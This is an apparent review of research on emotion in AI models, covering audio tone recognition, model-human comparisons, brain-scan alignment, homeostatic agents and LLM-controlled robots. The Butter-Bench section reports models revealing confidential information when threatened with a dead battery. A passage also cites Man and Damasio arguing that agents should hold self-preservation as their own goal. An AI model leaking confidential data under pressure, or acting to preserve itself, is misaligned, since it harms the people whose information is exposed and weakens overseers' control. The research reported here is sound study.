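Removing random neurons made almost no difference, so the two better methods did find neurons that contribute to recognising one emotion. Removing the most active neurons from Audio Flamingo 3, however, damaged its recognition of every emotion. Amplifying the selective neurons had a smaller effect than removing them, raising accuracy on their emotion by about 2 to 3 points. The selective neurons cluster in the first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22, and those found with one collection work only partly on another.

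These neurons belong to the part of each model that also processes text. People who sound angry often say angry things, so a neuron that is active during angry speech could be responding to the words, the tone or both. To separate them, researchers need recordings of the same words spoken in different tones.

### Tone of voice or words

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) compares models' answers when they have only the words, only the sound, or both. In one test, Baichuan-Omni labelled 79 per cent of the angry examples neutral when it had only the words. With only the sound, it still labelled 69 per cent neutral and 7 per cent angry.

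In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether models consider tone when judging how an assistant should reply. They used synthetic speech to produce the same sentence in two emotional tones and wrote a suitable reply for each. In the ordinary version, a model hears one recording and chooses between the two replies. In an easier version, it hears both recordings and matches them with the replies. Because the words are identical, a model that ignores tone should get half the answers right in either version.

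They also used whole conversations. Suppose an assistant fails to book a hotel and later fails to set a reminder. The user may start to sound frustrated after the first failure or only after the second, and a good reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the listener had instructions to pay attention to emotion.

| Listener | Sentence, one recording | Sentence, both recordings | Conversation, one recording | Conversation, both recordings |
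|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| People (median) | 63.0 | not tested | 90.0 | not tested |

People did only a little better than chance on single sentences, so a low score there is weak evidence that a model is insensitive to tone. The conversations are a fairer test because people found them easy. Every model scored close to chance when it heard one version, including Qwen2.5-Omni, in which Zhao and colleagues had found neurons selective for particular emotions. Such neurons evidently don't guarantee that a model will use a speaker's tone to choose a reply. Newer models have replaced several of those tested and may do better.

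The Gemini models' high scores with both recordings show that information about tone reaches them. To find where the models failed, Miller and colleagues asked each one to name the emotion in a recording and, separately, to choose a reply after reading what the emotion was. Even on the single sentences where Gemini 3 Pro did both tasks correctly, it chose the wrong reply from the recording alone 26 per cent of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. Recordings of real people saying the single sentences produced much the same pattern of failures, so the synthetic voices are unlikely to be the cause.

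## Comparisons with human judgements and brain activity

Text and image vectors can be arranged similarly inside one model even if that arrangement doesn't resemble anything in people. To compare models with people, researchers give both the same words or videos and collect their ratings or choices. They can also test how well a model's answers predict the brain activity of people watching the videos.

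### Ratings of words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 4,442 English words that people had rated on 18 properties. Seven of these, including valence, arousal and imageability (how easy something is to imagine), don't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, and five concern actions with parts of the body. They gave four models much the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

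GPT-3.5's valence ratings correlated at 0.90 with the human averages. For arousal and other properties, the models' correlations were above 0.6. Xu and colleagues also compared how well a model agreed with individual raters and how well those raters agreed with each other. The table gives the difference in standard deviations. A negative number means the model agreed with a typical person better than another person did.

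| Property | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Imageability | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Experience through sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Experience through sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

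The negative numbers don't mean that the models understand valence and arousal better than people do. One person's ratings include personal tastes and mistakes, whereas a model's are probably closer to the average opinion. Memorised ratings are unlikely to explain the good results for valence and arousal. The models might have seen the published ratings during training, but the sensory and motor ratings were published too, and most of the models did badly on those.

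The row for sensations inside the body matters most for theories that tie emotion to the body. Both text-only models could judge how exciting a word is, but they were much worse at judging how much people experience its meaning through internal sensations. Someone who agrees with James or Barsalou would expect this kind of gap. Images don't obviously close it, since GPT-4 came close to human agreement but Gemini did no better than PaLM.

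Images probably do help with visual properties. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5, and Gemini on PaLM, for properties whose human ratings correlate more strongly with ratings of visual experience. The strength of this correlation explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement for the first pair and 26 per cent for the second. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with human ratings of imageability was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

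However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its exposure to images. The gap on taste also fell, from 2.79 to 0.05. People's ratings of taste and vision are almost unrelated (0.01), so something other than images must have contributed. GPT-4 had little room to improve on arousal, because GPT-3.5 already agreed with individual raters better than they agreed with each other.

Low scores on sensory properties don't prove that text lacks the information either. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that language may already carry a lot of sensory knowledge, which would make it hard to separate the contributions of language and sensory experience. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved their performance. If the improvement extends to words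 left out of that training, the models probably already had much of the information but did not use it when asked for a rating. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that structure for colour, pitch, emotion and taste appears inside text-trained models, at some layers more than others.

### Predicting how a video makes people feel

Predicting how people will feel during a film clip is harder than rating the word "funeral", because it depends on what happens in the clip and who is watching. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini's predictions with people's ratings of 550 short clips on 80 emotions. Four people had rated each emotion, so the researchers first split them into two pairs to see how well people agree.

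The two pairs' ratings of a single clip had an average correlation of only 0.31. The pattern of similarities among the clips was much more consistent, at 0.86. People may disagree about whether a clip evokes joy or amusement but still agree on which other clips it most resembles.

Calculating that second figure requires knowing which clip is which. Asanuma and colleagues therefore also used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which ignores the labels and searches for the pairing of clips that best preserves the distances among them. Between the two human groups, this method matched 16 per cent of clips with themselves, compared with about 1 per cent for shuffled data. With the clips divided into ten broad groups, it matched 66 per cent with a clip from the same group, compared with 17 to 19 per cent for shuffled data.

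Gemini's overall arrangement was also strongly similar to the human one. Matching the two arrangements without labels worked well for groups of clips but less well for individual clips. A model can thus place a clip among the frightening ones but in the wrong position within that group. The human figures show that exact matching is hard for people too.

Gemini's average correlation with people on single clips was 0.37, higher than the 0.31 between the two human groups, but this doesn't make Gemini better than a person at the task. If the two groups share one underlying opinion and differ only by random noise, a perfect predictor of that opinion would correlate with either group at about √0.31 ≈ 0.56. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) also found that multimodal models' ratings of still images correlated well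 with people's.

### Choosing the odd one out

Rating emotions from a fixed list of names limits what raters can express. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoided such a list by presenting three videos at a time and asking a model which one evokes a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. The study used 2,180 clips averaging about five seconds. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, was given the clips themselves, while Llama 3.1, a text-only model with 70 billion, was given descriptions written by people.

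The clips can form about 1.7 billion sets of three. Du and colleagues made three sets from every pair of clips, adding a randomly chosen third clip each time, which gave 7.1 million sets. Qwen2-VL judged all of them and Llama judged 5.5 million.

The next step turned these choices into a map. An algorithm gives each clip a list of numbers, none of them negative, and multiplies the lists of two clips entry by entry to get a similarity score. For clips *a*, *b* and *c*, the predicted probability that *c* is the odd one out is

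e^(*a*·*b*) / (e^(*a*·*b*) + e^(*a*·*c*) + e^(*b*·*c*)).

Suppose each clip has just two numbers, with a car crash at (1.5, 0), a haunted house at (1, 0.5) and a kitten at (0, 1.5). The similarity scores are 1.5 for the crash and the house, 0 for the crash and the kitten, and 0.75 for the house and the kitten. The formula then gives the kitten a 59 per cent chance of being the odd one out, the crash 28 per cent and the house 13 per cent. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until such probabilities fit the model's choices as well as possible. It also penalises large totals, which pushes many of the numbers towards zero and makes each dimension easier to interpret. Predictions stopped improving at about 30 dimensions, so the researchers used 30.

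The algorithm's dimensions came without labels, so Du and colleagues interpreted them by correlating each one with people's ratings of the clips on 34 emotion categories and 14 broader scales, such as valence, arousal and control. About half the dimensions in each model mixed categories with broader scales. One of Llama's, for instance, combined disgust and horror with a sense that things are getting worse. This suggests that a list of separate emotions and a few continuous axes each describe part of the structure. However, the researchers counted a dimension as interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any label, which is a very lenient threshold.

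Du and colleagues argue that seeing the videos let Qwen2-VL make finer distinctions than Llama, such as separating romance from sexual desire. Their full list of dimensions gives this claim only mixed support. The table shows the highest correlation listed for several emotions. A dash means the emotion is not among the main labels of any dimension, though it may still correlate with one.

| Emotion | Llama 3.1, descriptions | Qwen2-VL, video |
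|---|---|---|
| Craving | – | 0.79 |
| Nostalgia | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Anger | – | 0.46 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Fear | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Amusement | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Sadness | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The preprint cites anxiety in extreme sports as an example of what Llama missed, yet one of Llama's dimensions covers excitement, anxiety and fear. Llama's map was also slightly better than Qwen2-VL's at placing clips in their human emotion categories. The right category was among the nearest three of 27 for 72 per cent of clips with Llama, 70 per cent with Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent by guessing.

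In the preprint, the researchers simulated human choices on the odd-one-out task instead of having people do it. They used existing ratings and treated the two clips with the most similar ratings as the pair. They later collected about 30,000 judgements from 100 volunteers and compared them with the choices of 17 models, according to *硅基生命？* (赵, 2026), a Chinese news article about the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December 2026.

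### Predicting brain scans

Du and colleagues compared each map with brain scans of five people who had watched the same clips for an earlier study. They fitted an equation that predicts the activity of each small volume of brain tissue from a clip's 30 numbers, and tested it on clips left out of the fitting. They also used representational similarity analysis to test whether clips that are close together on the map evoke similar patterns of brain activity.

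Qwen2-VL's map matched brain activity better than Llama's did. The advantage was clearest in areas involved in understanding other people, such as the temporoparietal junction, and in high-level visual areas. More surprisingly, Qwen2-VL's map also did better than maps made from human ratings, scoring up to 160 per cent of their score in some places. It still did better when the ratings on categories and broader scales were combined.

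According to the preprint's subtitle, the model reveals the brain's geometry of emotion more accurately than human self-reports. But the self-reports came from online raters, 9 to 17 per clip, not from the five people in the scanner. Qwen2-VL's choices may also reflect what a clip shows, not just the emotion it evokes. For example, a dimension for craving could separate food from everything else, and visual areas would respond to food whether or not the viewer was hungry.

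The published version addresses part of this problem. According to 赵, the link between the model's map and brain activity remained after the researchers removed visual, motion and general semantic information. The claim about human ratings is also more modest now. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, a revised preprint, describes the accuracy in its abstract as "matching or exceeding" that of self-reports.

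All these maps come from models' answers, so they don't test whether the emotion vectors inside a model resemble anything in the brain. For a more direct comparison, Ma and Li (2026) adapted Sofroniew and colleagues' probes to score the emotional content of each word in a Mandarin audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They wanted to test whether listeners' brains track this information in addition to the sounds and word meanings.

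### Learning from images or looking at them

In their preprint, Du and colleagues interpret Qwen2-VL's advantage over Llama as evidence for sensory grounding. On this reading, learning from images gave Qwen2-VL emotion concepts that are more like the brain's.

The comparison can't establish that, because the two models also received different inputs. Qwen2-VL saw the clips, as the people in the scanner did, while Llama read a description of each. "A man rides a bicycle off a cliff" leaves out how fast he was going, how far he fell and what his face looked like. A person who read the description would probably also predict the viewers' brain activity less well than one who watched the clip, even though both had learned about emotion through all their senses. The models also differ in size and come from different companies, so their answers might differ for reasons unrelated to images even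 if both were given the same text.

Descriptions preserve a good deal of a scene's content. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that language models' representations predict the brain's responses to both images and language. Llama's disadvantage may therefore be small for scenes that a sentence can sum up and larger for those that depend on timing or expression.

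Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of input by giving the same text to a vision-language model and to the language model it was built from. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this for concepts in general in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. Seventeen people had thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird", "table" and "emotion", while having their brains scanned. Each concept appeared in sentences, in clouds of related words, and beside pictures.

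The researchers looked for parts of the brain that respond to a concept in the same way whether it is presented as a sentence, a picture or a word cloud. For each small volume of tissue, they listed its average responses to the 180 concepts in each format, correlated the three lists with one another and averaged the three correlations. Responses in three regions of the left hemisphere were especially consistent. Across the whole cortex, more consistent responses were also easier to predict from language models. The correlation between consistency and prediction accuracy was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, because many visual areas respond strongly to an image without representing the concept.

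One of the three regions is involved in vision and responds little to language. Even there, the models better predicted the tissue that responded more consistently than the rest, so their similarity to the brain extends beyond language processing.

Ryskina and colleagues then compared the arrangement of the concepts in 15 models with their arrangement in these regions. When given only text, the vision-language models LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL matched the brain about as well as the language models they were built from, so learning from images had made little difference by itself. Adding the pictures improved the match, most clearly in the region involved in vision. Part of this improvement may be due to averaging over more stimuli, which reduces noise.

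If emotion follows the same pattern, Qwen2-VL's advantage in the video study came mostly from having the clips as input. The model would still have needed training on images to process them, but that training would not have improved its concept of fear. However, emotion might differ from concepts such as "bird", and Ryskina and colleagues' measure may miss small effects of training.

Du and colleagues' method could separate the effect of training on images from the effect of seeing the videos. Qwen2-VL and the language model it was built from would both choose the odd one out from the same written descriptions. If Qwen2-VL's map still matched the brain better, training on images would have changed its knowledge of emotion. Qwen2-VL would then repeat the task with the videos, and any further improvement would come from seeing them.

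### Faces and phrases in the prefrontal cortex

The case for learning emotion from text would be stronger if the brain mapped emotion the same way for words and faces. In a study published in November 2026, Ma and Kragel tested whether the 60-degree pattern they found in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has the same orientation for phrases as for faces.

After each change of expression or pair of phrases, the 18 participants judged whether valence or arousal had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Suppose a person's pattern for phrases lines up with movements through valence and arousal at 10, 70 and 130 degrees, and so on every 60 degrees. If faces use the same coordinates, changes of expression at 10 and 70 degrees should evoke more similar activity than changes at 10 and 40 degrees.

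Ma and Kragel found this effect when they estimated the orientation from phrases and tested it on faces, and the other way round. The differences were small. Over all trials, activity patterns had an average correlation of 0.080 for aligned movements and 0.073 for misaligned ones. The result also depended partly on how they drew the map. When they derived it from ratings of emotion categories instead of valence and arousal, the orientation carried over from phrases to faces but not from faces to phrases.

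A frightened face and a frightening phrase may still evoke different activity, even though the orientation is shared. The researchers compared faces with faces and phrases with phrases, and only the orientation was common to both. Similarly, text and image vectors in vision-language models have partly shared relations even though they point in largely different directions. Ma and Kragel did not compare their scans with a model, so it is unknown whether any language model arranges valence and arousal in this repeating pattern.

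## Systems with a body to regulate

People's emotions depend on the state of their bodies as well as on what they see and read. The smell of food pleases a hungry person and may disgust someone who has just overeaten. Engineers can build a similar dependence into an embodied system by rewarding it for homeostasis, which means keeping its internal variables within bounds.

### Reward as a fall in need

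In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what counts as a reward, as Han and colleagues did when they gave their models 20 points for reaching one kind of tile. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate reward from the needs of a body. Each internal variable has an ideal value, called its set point. The drive is how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive.

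Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and the current level is 6, so the drive is 4. Food worth 3 units raises energy to 9 and cuts the drive to 1, so the reward is 3. If energy is already at 9, the same food takes it past the set point to 12. The drive then rises from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1.

The value of food depends on the state of the eater's body, which a description of the food doesn't include. Text describes this dependence, so a language model can learn that a full person refuses a second helping. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that language models represent hunger and fatigue as well as emotions. But a text-only model has no energy level of its own to make food good or bad for it.

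Keramati and Gutkin's full formula for the drive is (Σ|*h*\* − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*), where *h* is the level of a variable, *h*\* is its set point and the sum runs over all the variables. The example above uses *m* = *n* = 1, which makes food equally rewarding at energy levels of 4 and 6. The formula matches animal behaviour better when *n* is greater than *m* and both are above 1. The table shows the reward for the same 3 units of food with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2.

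| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 6, no thirst | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Energy 4, no thirst | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Energy 6, water 4 below its set point | 22.6 | 16.0 | 6.6 |

Hunger now makes food more rewarding, and thirst makes it less rewarding. An agent with this drive also avoids risk. At an energy level of 6, a guaranteed 2 units of food gives a reward of 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives an average reward of 8.

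Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight (discounting). Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent whose drive goes from 4 to 9 and then to 1 would earn 3, the same as one that goes straight from 4 to 1 and stays there, although the first might starve on the way. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, the detour earns −5 + 0.9 × 8 = 2.2, while the direct route still earns 3.

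Such an agent can also act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers animals' body temperature, but when a signal preceded every injection, the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because it kept temperature closer to its set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) adds that an agent may accept a larger deviation for a while if it helps later, as a body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. It also describes simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies simply because they had to reach food.

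### From needs to named emotions

A fall in drive resembles valence, since it separates what is good for the system from what is bad for it, but it doesn't by itself separate fear from anger. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, found that designers have usually added such distinctions by hand.

One of the earliest examples is a robot that Gadanho and Hallam described in 1998. Its internal variables included hunger, pain, restlessness and temperature. Pain rose when the robot hit something, and restlessness rose when it made no progress. The program computed sadness from low energy, anger from high restlessness, and fear from collisions, with less fear if the robot was hungry or restless. It computed happiness from falling hunger or frequent use of the motors.

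Other designers combined all the needs into one measure of well-being, a constant minus the drive, and called a rise in it happiness. With a constant of 10, the well-being of the hungry agent in the first example rises from 6 to 9 when it eats. Its happiness is 3, the same as its reward, so calling it happiness doesn't change the calculation. Some definitions depend on what the agent has learned about the future. Salichs and Malfaz set an agent's fear of a place to the worst value it had ever assigned to an action there.

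The same word can also refer to unrelated quantities. Moerland and colleagues report that designers have computed an agent's sense of control from how often it has visited a state, its ratio of successes to failures, or how close it is to a better state. Some modelled emotions change the agent's rewards, learning or choice of action, while others have no effect on its behaviour.

Moerland and colleagues stress that these agents do not learn their emotions. The designer attaches an emotion to some quantity in the agent's decision process. With emotion vectors, the network first learns a pattern, and researchers then have to work out what to call it. We know where fear is in Gadanho and Hallam's robot because its designers put it there, but we can't learn from the robot whether a system with needs would develop anything like fear without a designer's help.

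Recent proposals mostly continue this tradition. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives a reinforcement-learning agent three extra internal variables, computed from its recent rewards and prediction errors. One, labelled curiosity, measures how varied the agent's recent states have been. The variables describe how well the agent is learning, and none corresponds to a bodily need. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that an agent's estimates of its internal state should both supply its reward and adjust how it learns, for example by treating its own uncertainty as something to regulate.

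### Machines that can be harmed

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, a 2019 article by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, notes that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, so that its needs do more than supply a reward. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose building robots that can sense danger to their own existence and would then have to develop something equivalent to feelings to survive.

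That last step is a conjecture. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents regulate themselves using only a drive and a learning rule, so successful self-regulation is not evidence of feeling.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability more precisely. A body is vulnerable if its internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state, so the agent has more trouble looking after itself as its condition worsens. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent whose energy falls below a threshold can't move and depends on a partner to feed it.

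Their simplest experiment has two agents, only one of which can reach food. At each step this agent either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of turning low at each step unless the agent eats. The researchers compared an agent that could observe its partner's energy with one whose drive included half of its partner's drive. Agents that could only observe almost never shared. Agents with the coupled drive shared often, and those that could also observe their partner's energy learned to share when the partner needed it.

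The definition of the drive largely guarantees this result. Low energy adds 2.94 to an agent's drive, so a well-fed agent that passes its food risks an average increase of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 on the next step. It gets nothing in return without coupling, but with coupling, feeding a hungry partner cuts its own drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. The experiment still clearly illustrates how a system can have accurate information about another's distress without that information affecting what it does until its own reward depends on that distress.

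In another version, the agent could see only its partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's energy. The agent knew its own energy, so it learned to decode energy from its own expressions and then applied the decoder to its partner. This works because both agents express energy in the same way.

### Robots run by language models

Connecting a language model to a robot gives it a body in the everyday sense. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had commercial language models control a small wheeled robot in an office. The models chose actions such as driving, taking a photograph and returning to the charging dock, and could check the battery level.

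During development, the robot's battery ran low while its dock was faulty. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, wrote pages of increasingly wild text, including a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety" and a musical about failing to dock. The researchers could not reproduce this in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

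A falling battery can't explain why the robot's tone changed from businesslike to apparent panic, because in the published excerpts the battery reading is 19 per cent both in the first replies and around the 25th attempt. The robot kept failing to dock and kept receiving the same instruction, much as users kept rejecting Gemma's answers in Soligo and colleagues' experiments. Much of the text also reads like a parody of films about robots, including a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

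Sharrock and colleagues later pressured other models with a low battery and a supposedly broken charger, which they offered to repair in return for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly without understanding that its contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to describe the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The published examples don't include the same requests without the threat to the battery, so it is unclear whether the threat made a difference.

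The robot is vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense, because with an empty battery it can't reach its charger. The language model has no corresponding drive to recharge. It receives the battery level as text, and its training did not reward it for keeping this battery charged. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), simulated hormones also reach the model as text. When an agent's cortisol is high, it reads in its prompt that it feels "a strong sense of guilt", so any guilt in its later behaviour could come from reading that sentence.

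Sharrock and colleagues examined only what the models wrote. No published study appears to have probed a robot-controlling language model's activations for emotion, or looked for learned emotion-like states inside a homeostatic agent. Researchers therefore can't yet compare how emotions are arranged in systems that have needs with how they are arranged in text-trained models. The nearest result is the reward-derived valence axis that Han and colleagues found, but their maze rewards were not tied to a bodily need.

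A study of homeostatic agents would have to look for more than valence. Yoshida and Man's agents estimate future reward as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, so their design already includes a linear probe for something like valence. It would be more informative to find that the network had developed separate patterns for, say, a threat the agent can escape and one it can't, and that altering these patterns changed the agent's behaviour in different ways.

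### What emotions do to the rest of the system

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, judge Claude by what emotions do in animals and people, and don't require it to have a body, facial expressions or conscious feeling. In their view, emotions mainly serve to interpret a situation in relation to a person's concerns and to reorganise how the person responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions, affects what the person remembers and creates a motive to escape. These changes last longer than a reflex and usually end when the situation is resolved.

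The psychologists find partial support for the first function in Sofroniew and colleagues' results, because Claude's representations respond to what a situation means. But they think a consistent vector for fear looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion. They argue that in people, the brain activity accompanying an emotion differs considerably from one instance to the next. They cite a meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues that found no brain regions consistently and specifically linked to individual emotions.

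This objection is weaker than it first appears. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged across 1,200 stories for each emotion, and an average gives a single direction however much the stories differ, so finding a fear vector doesn't show that Claude represents every instance of fear the same way. Human emotions may also vary less than the objection requires. Lettieri and colleagues found a code for emotion categories in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that did not depend on how people followed the film. Goldenberg and Gross's preferred description, abstract representations of emotion concepts, is also close to the one Sofroniew and colleagues use.

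Goldenberg and Gross's second, more serious argument is that Claude's emotion representations affect the output in the same way as any other feature of the context. They see no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting change in how Claude weighs new information. They also point out that the computation for each token has a fixed structure.

The sequence of operations is fixed, but what an attention head draws on at each token depends on the activations. Adding the "afraid" vector could make a model concentrate on the threatening words in a prompt, but nobody appears to have tested this. A model can also take longer over a decision by writing more reasoning first. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, steering with unpleasant emotions made the model more likely to stop and think, so it changed how the model reached a decision as well as what it decided. Motivation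 is harder to judge because, although steering changed which activities Claude preferred, Goldenberg and Gross count preferences as outputs and want evidence that the processing behind them changed.

Two months before the critique, Sofroniew and colleagues suggested that persistence may be the wrong test for a transformer. That is a reasonable response to the requirement for a lasting signal, but it doesn't address the requirement for reorganisation, because a model that retrieves "afraid" through attention at every token might still process everything else as before. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical assessment, also concludes that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

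Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model has emotions if its representations produced sustained changes in attention, speed and responses. They take collective emotion as a precedent. When a group faces a threat, its shared attention narrows and it decides faster, although no single body contains the group's fear. Researchers could look for the same signs in a model by briefly steering it toward "afraid", then measuring its attention and the length of its reasoning on later, unrelated material.

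### Storing an emotion and adding it back

An engineer can also build a lasting influence of this kind into a model. Jared Glover's system in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* stores an emotion vector and adds it back when a similar situation comes up. This imitates the bodily signals that Damasio thought his patients had lost. Glover tested the system in Gemma 3 1B, a very small model.

To make these vectors, or "echoes", Glover used a sparse autoencoder to find 310 features that were active on emotional passages and nearly inactive on neutral ones. Each echo combines the 50 features that best distinguish one event from the others. In some versions of the experiment, Glover also gave the model a written summary of the event, to compare the effect of information about the event with the effect of its echo.

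In the first task, the model read about being robbed, bitten and injured in a warehouse district and about pleasant events in a market. It then continued seven new scenes that resembled the warehouses to different degrees. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how threatening each continuation was without being told which version had produced it. In the second task, the model chose between a path where earlier travellers had been harmed and one where they had arrived safely.

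| What the model had | Increase in threat rating per step of similarity | Chose the safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.56 | 20% |
| Echo only | 0.80 | 22% |
| Summary only | 1.20 | 52% |
| Both | 1.13 | 80% |

The echo alone made the model's stories more sensitive to danger but did not improve its choices. Adding the echo to the summary raised safe choices from 52 to 80 per cent, which Glover interprets as replicating Damasio's finding that knowledge needs an emotional signal to guide action. However, the summary alone had a larger effect than the echo alone on both tasks, and adding the echo to the summary made no difference on the first task.

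The result for choices is also uncertain. With 40 responses per version, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from about 8 to 47 percentage points. Glover chose the echo's strength after trying several and seeing which improved choices, which tends to exaggerate an effect. At that strength, about half the responses turned into unrelated stories. The unaided model was also strongly biased towards the colour of the dangerous path and whichever path came first, so part of the task was to overcome these biases.

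The experiment doesn't involve a body. The echo comes from the model's activations while it reads a description of harm, and the model has no internal variable that the harm could push away from a set point. The experiment also never pairs the summary with a random vector or with the echo of a different event, so it can't show whether the remembered emotion improved the choices or whether another disturbance of the same size would have helped the model act on the information in the summary.
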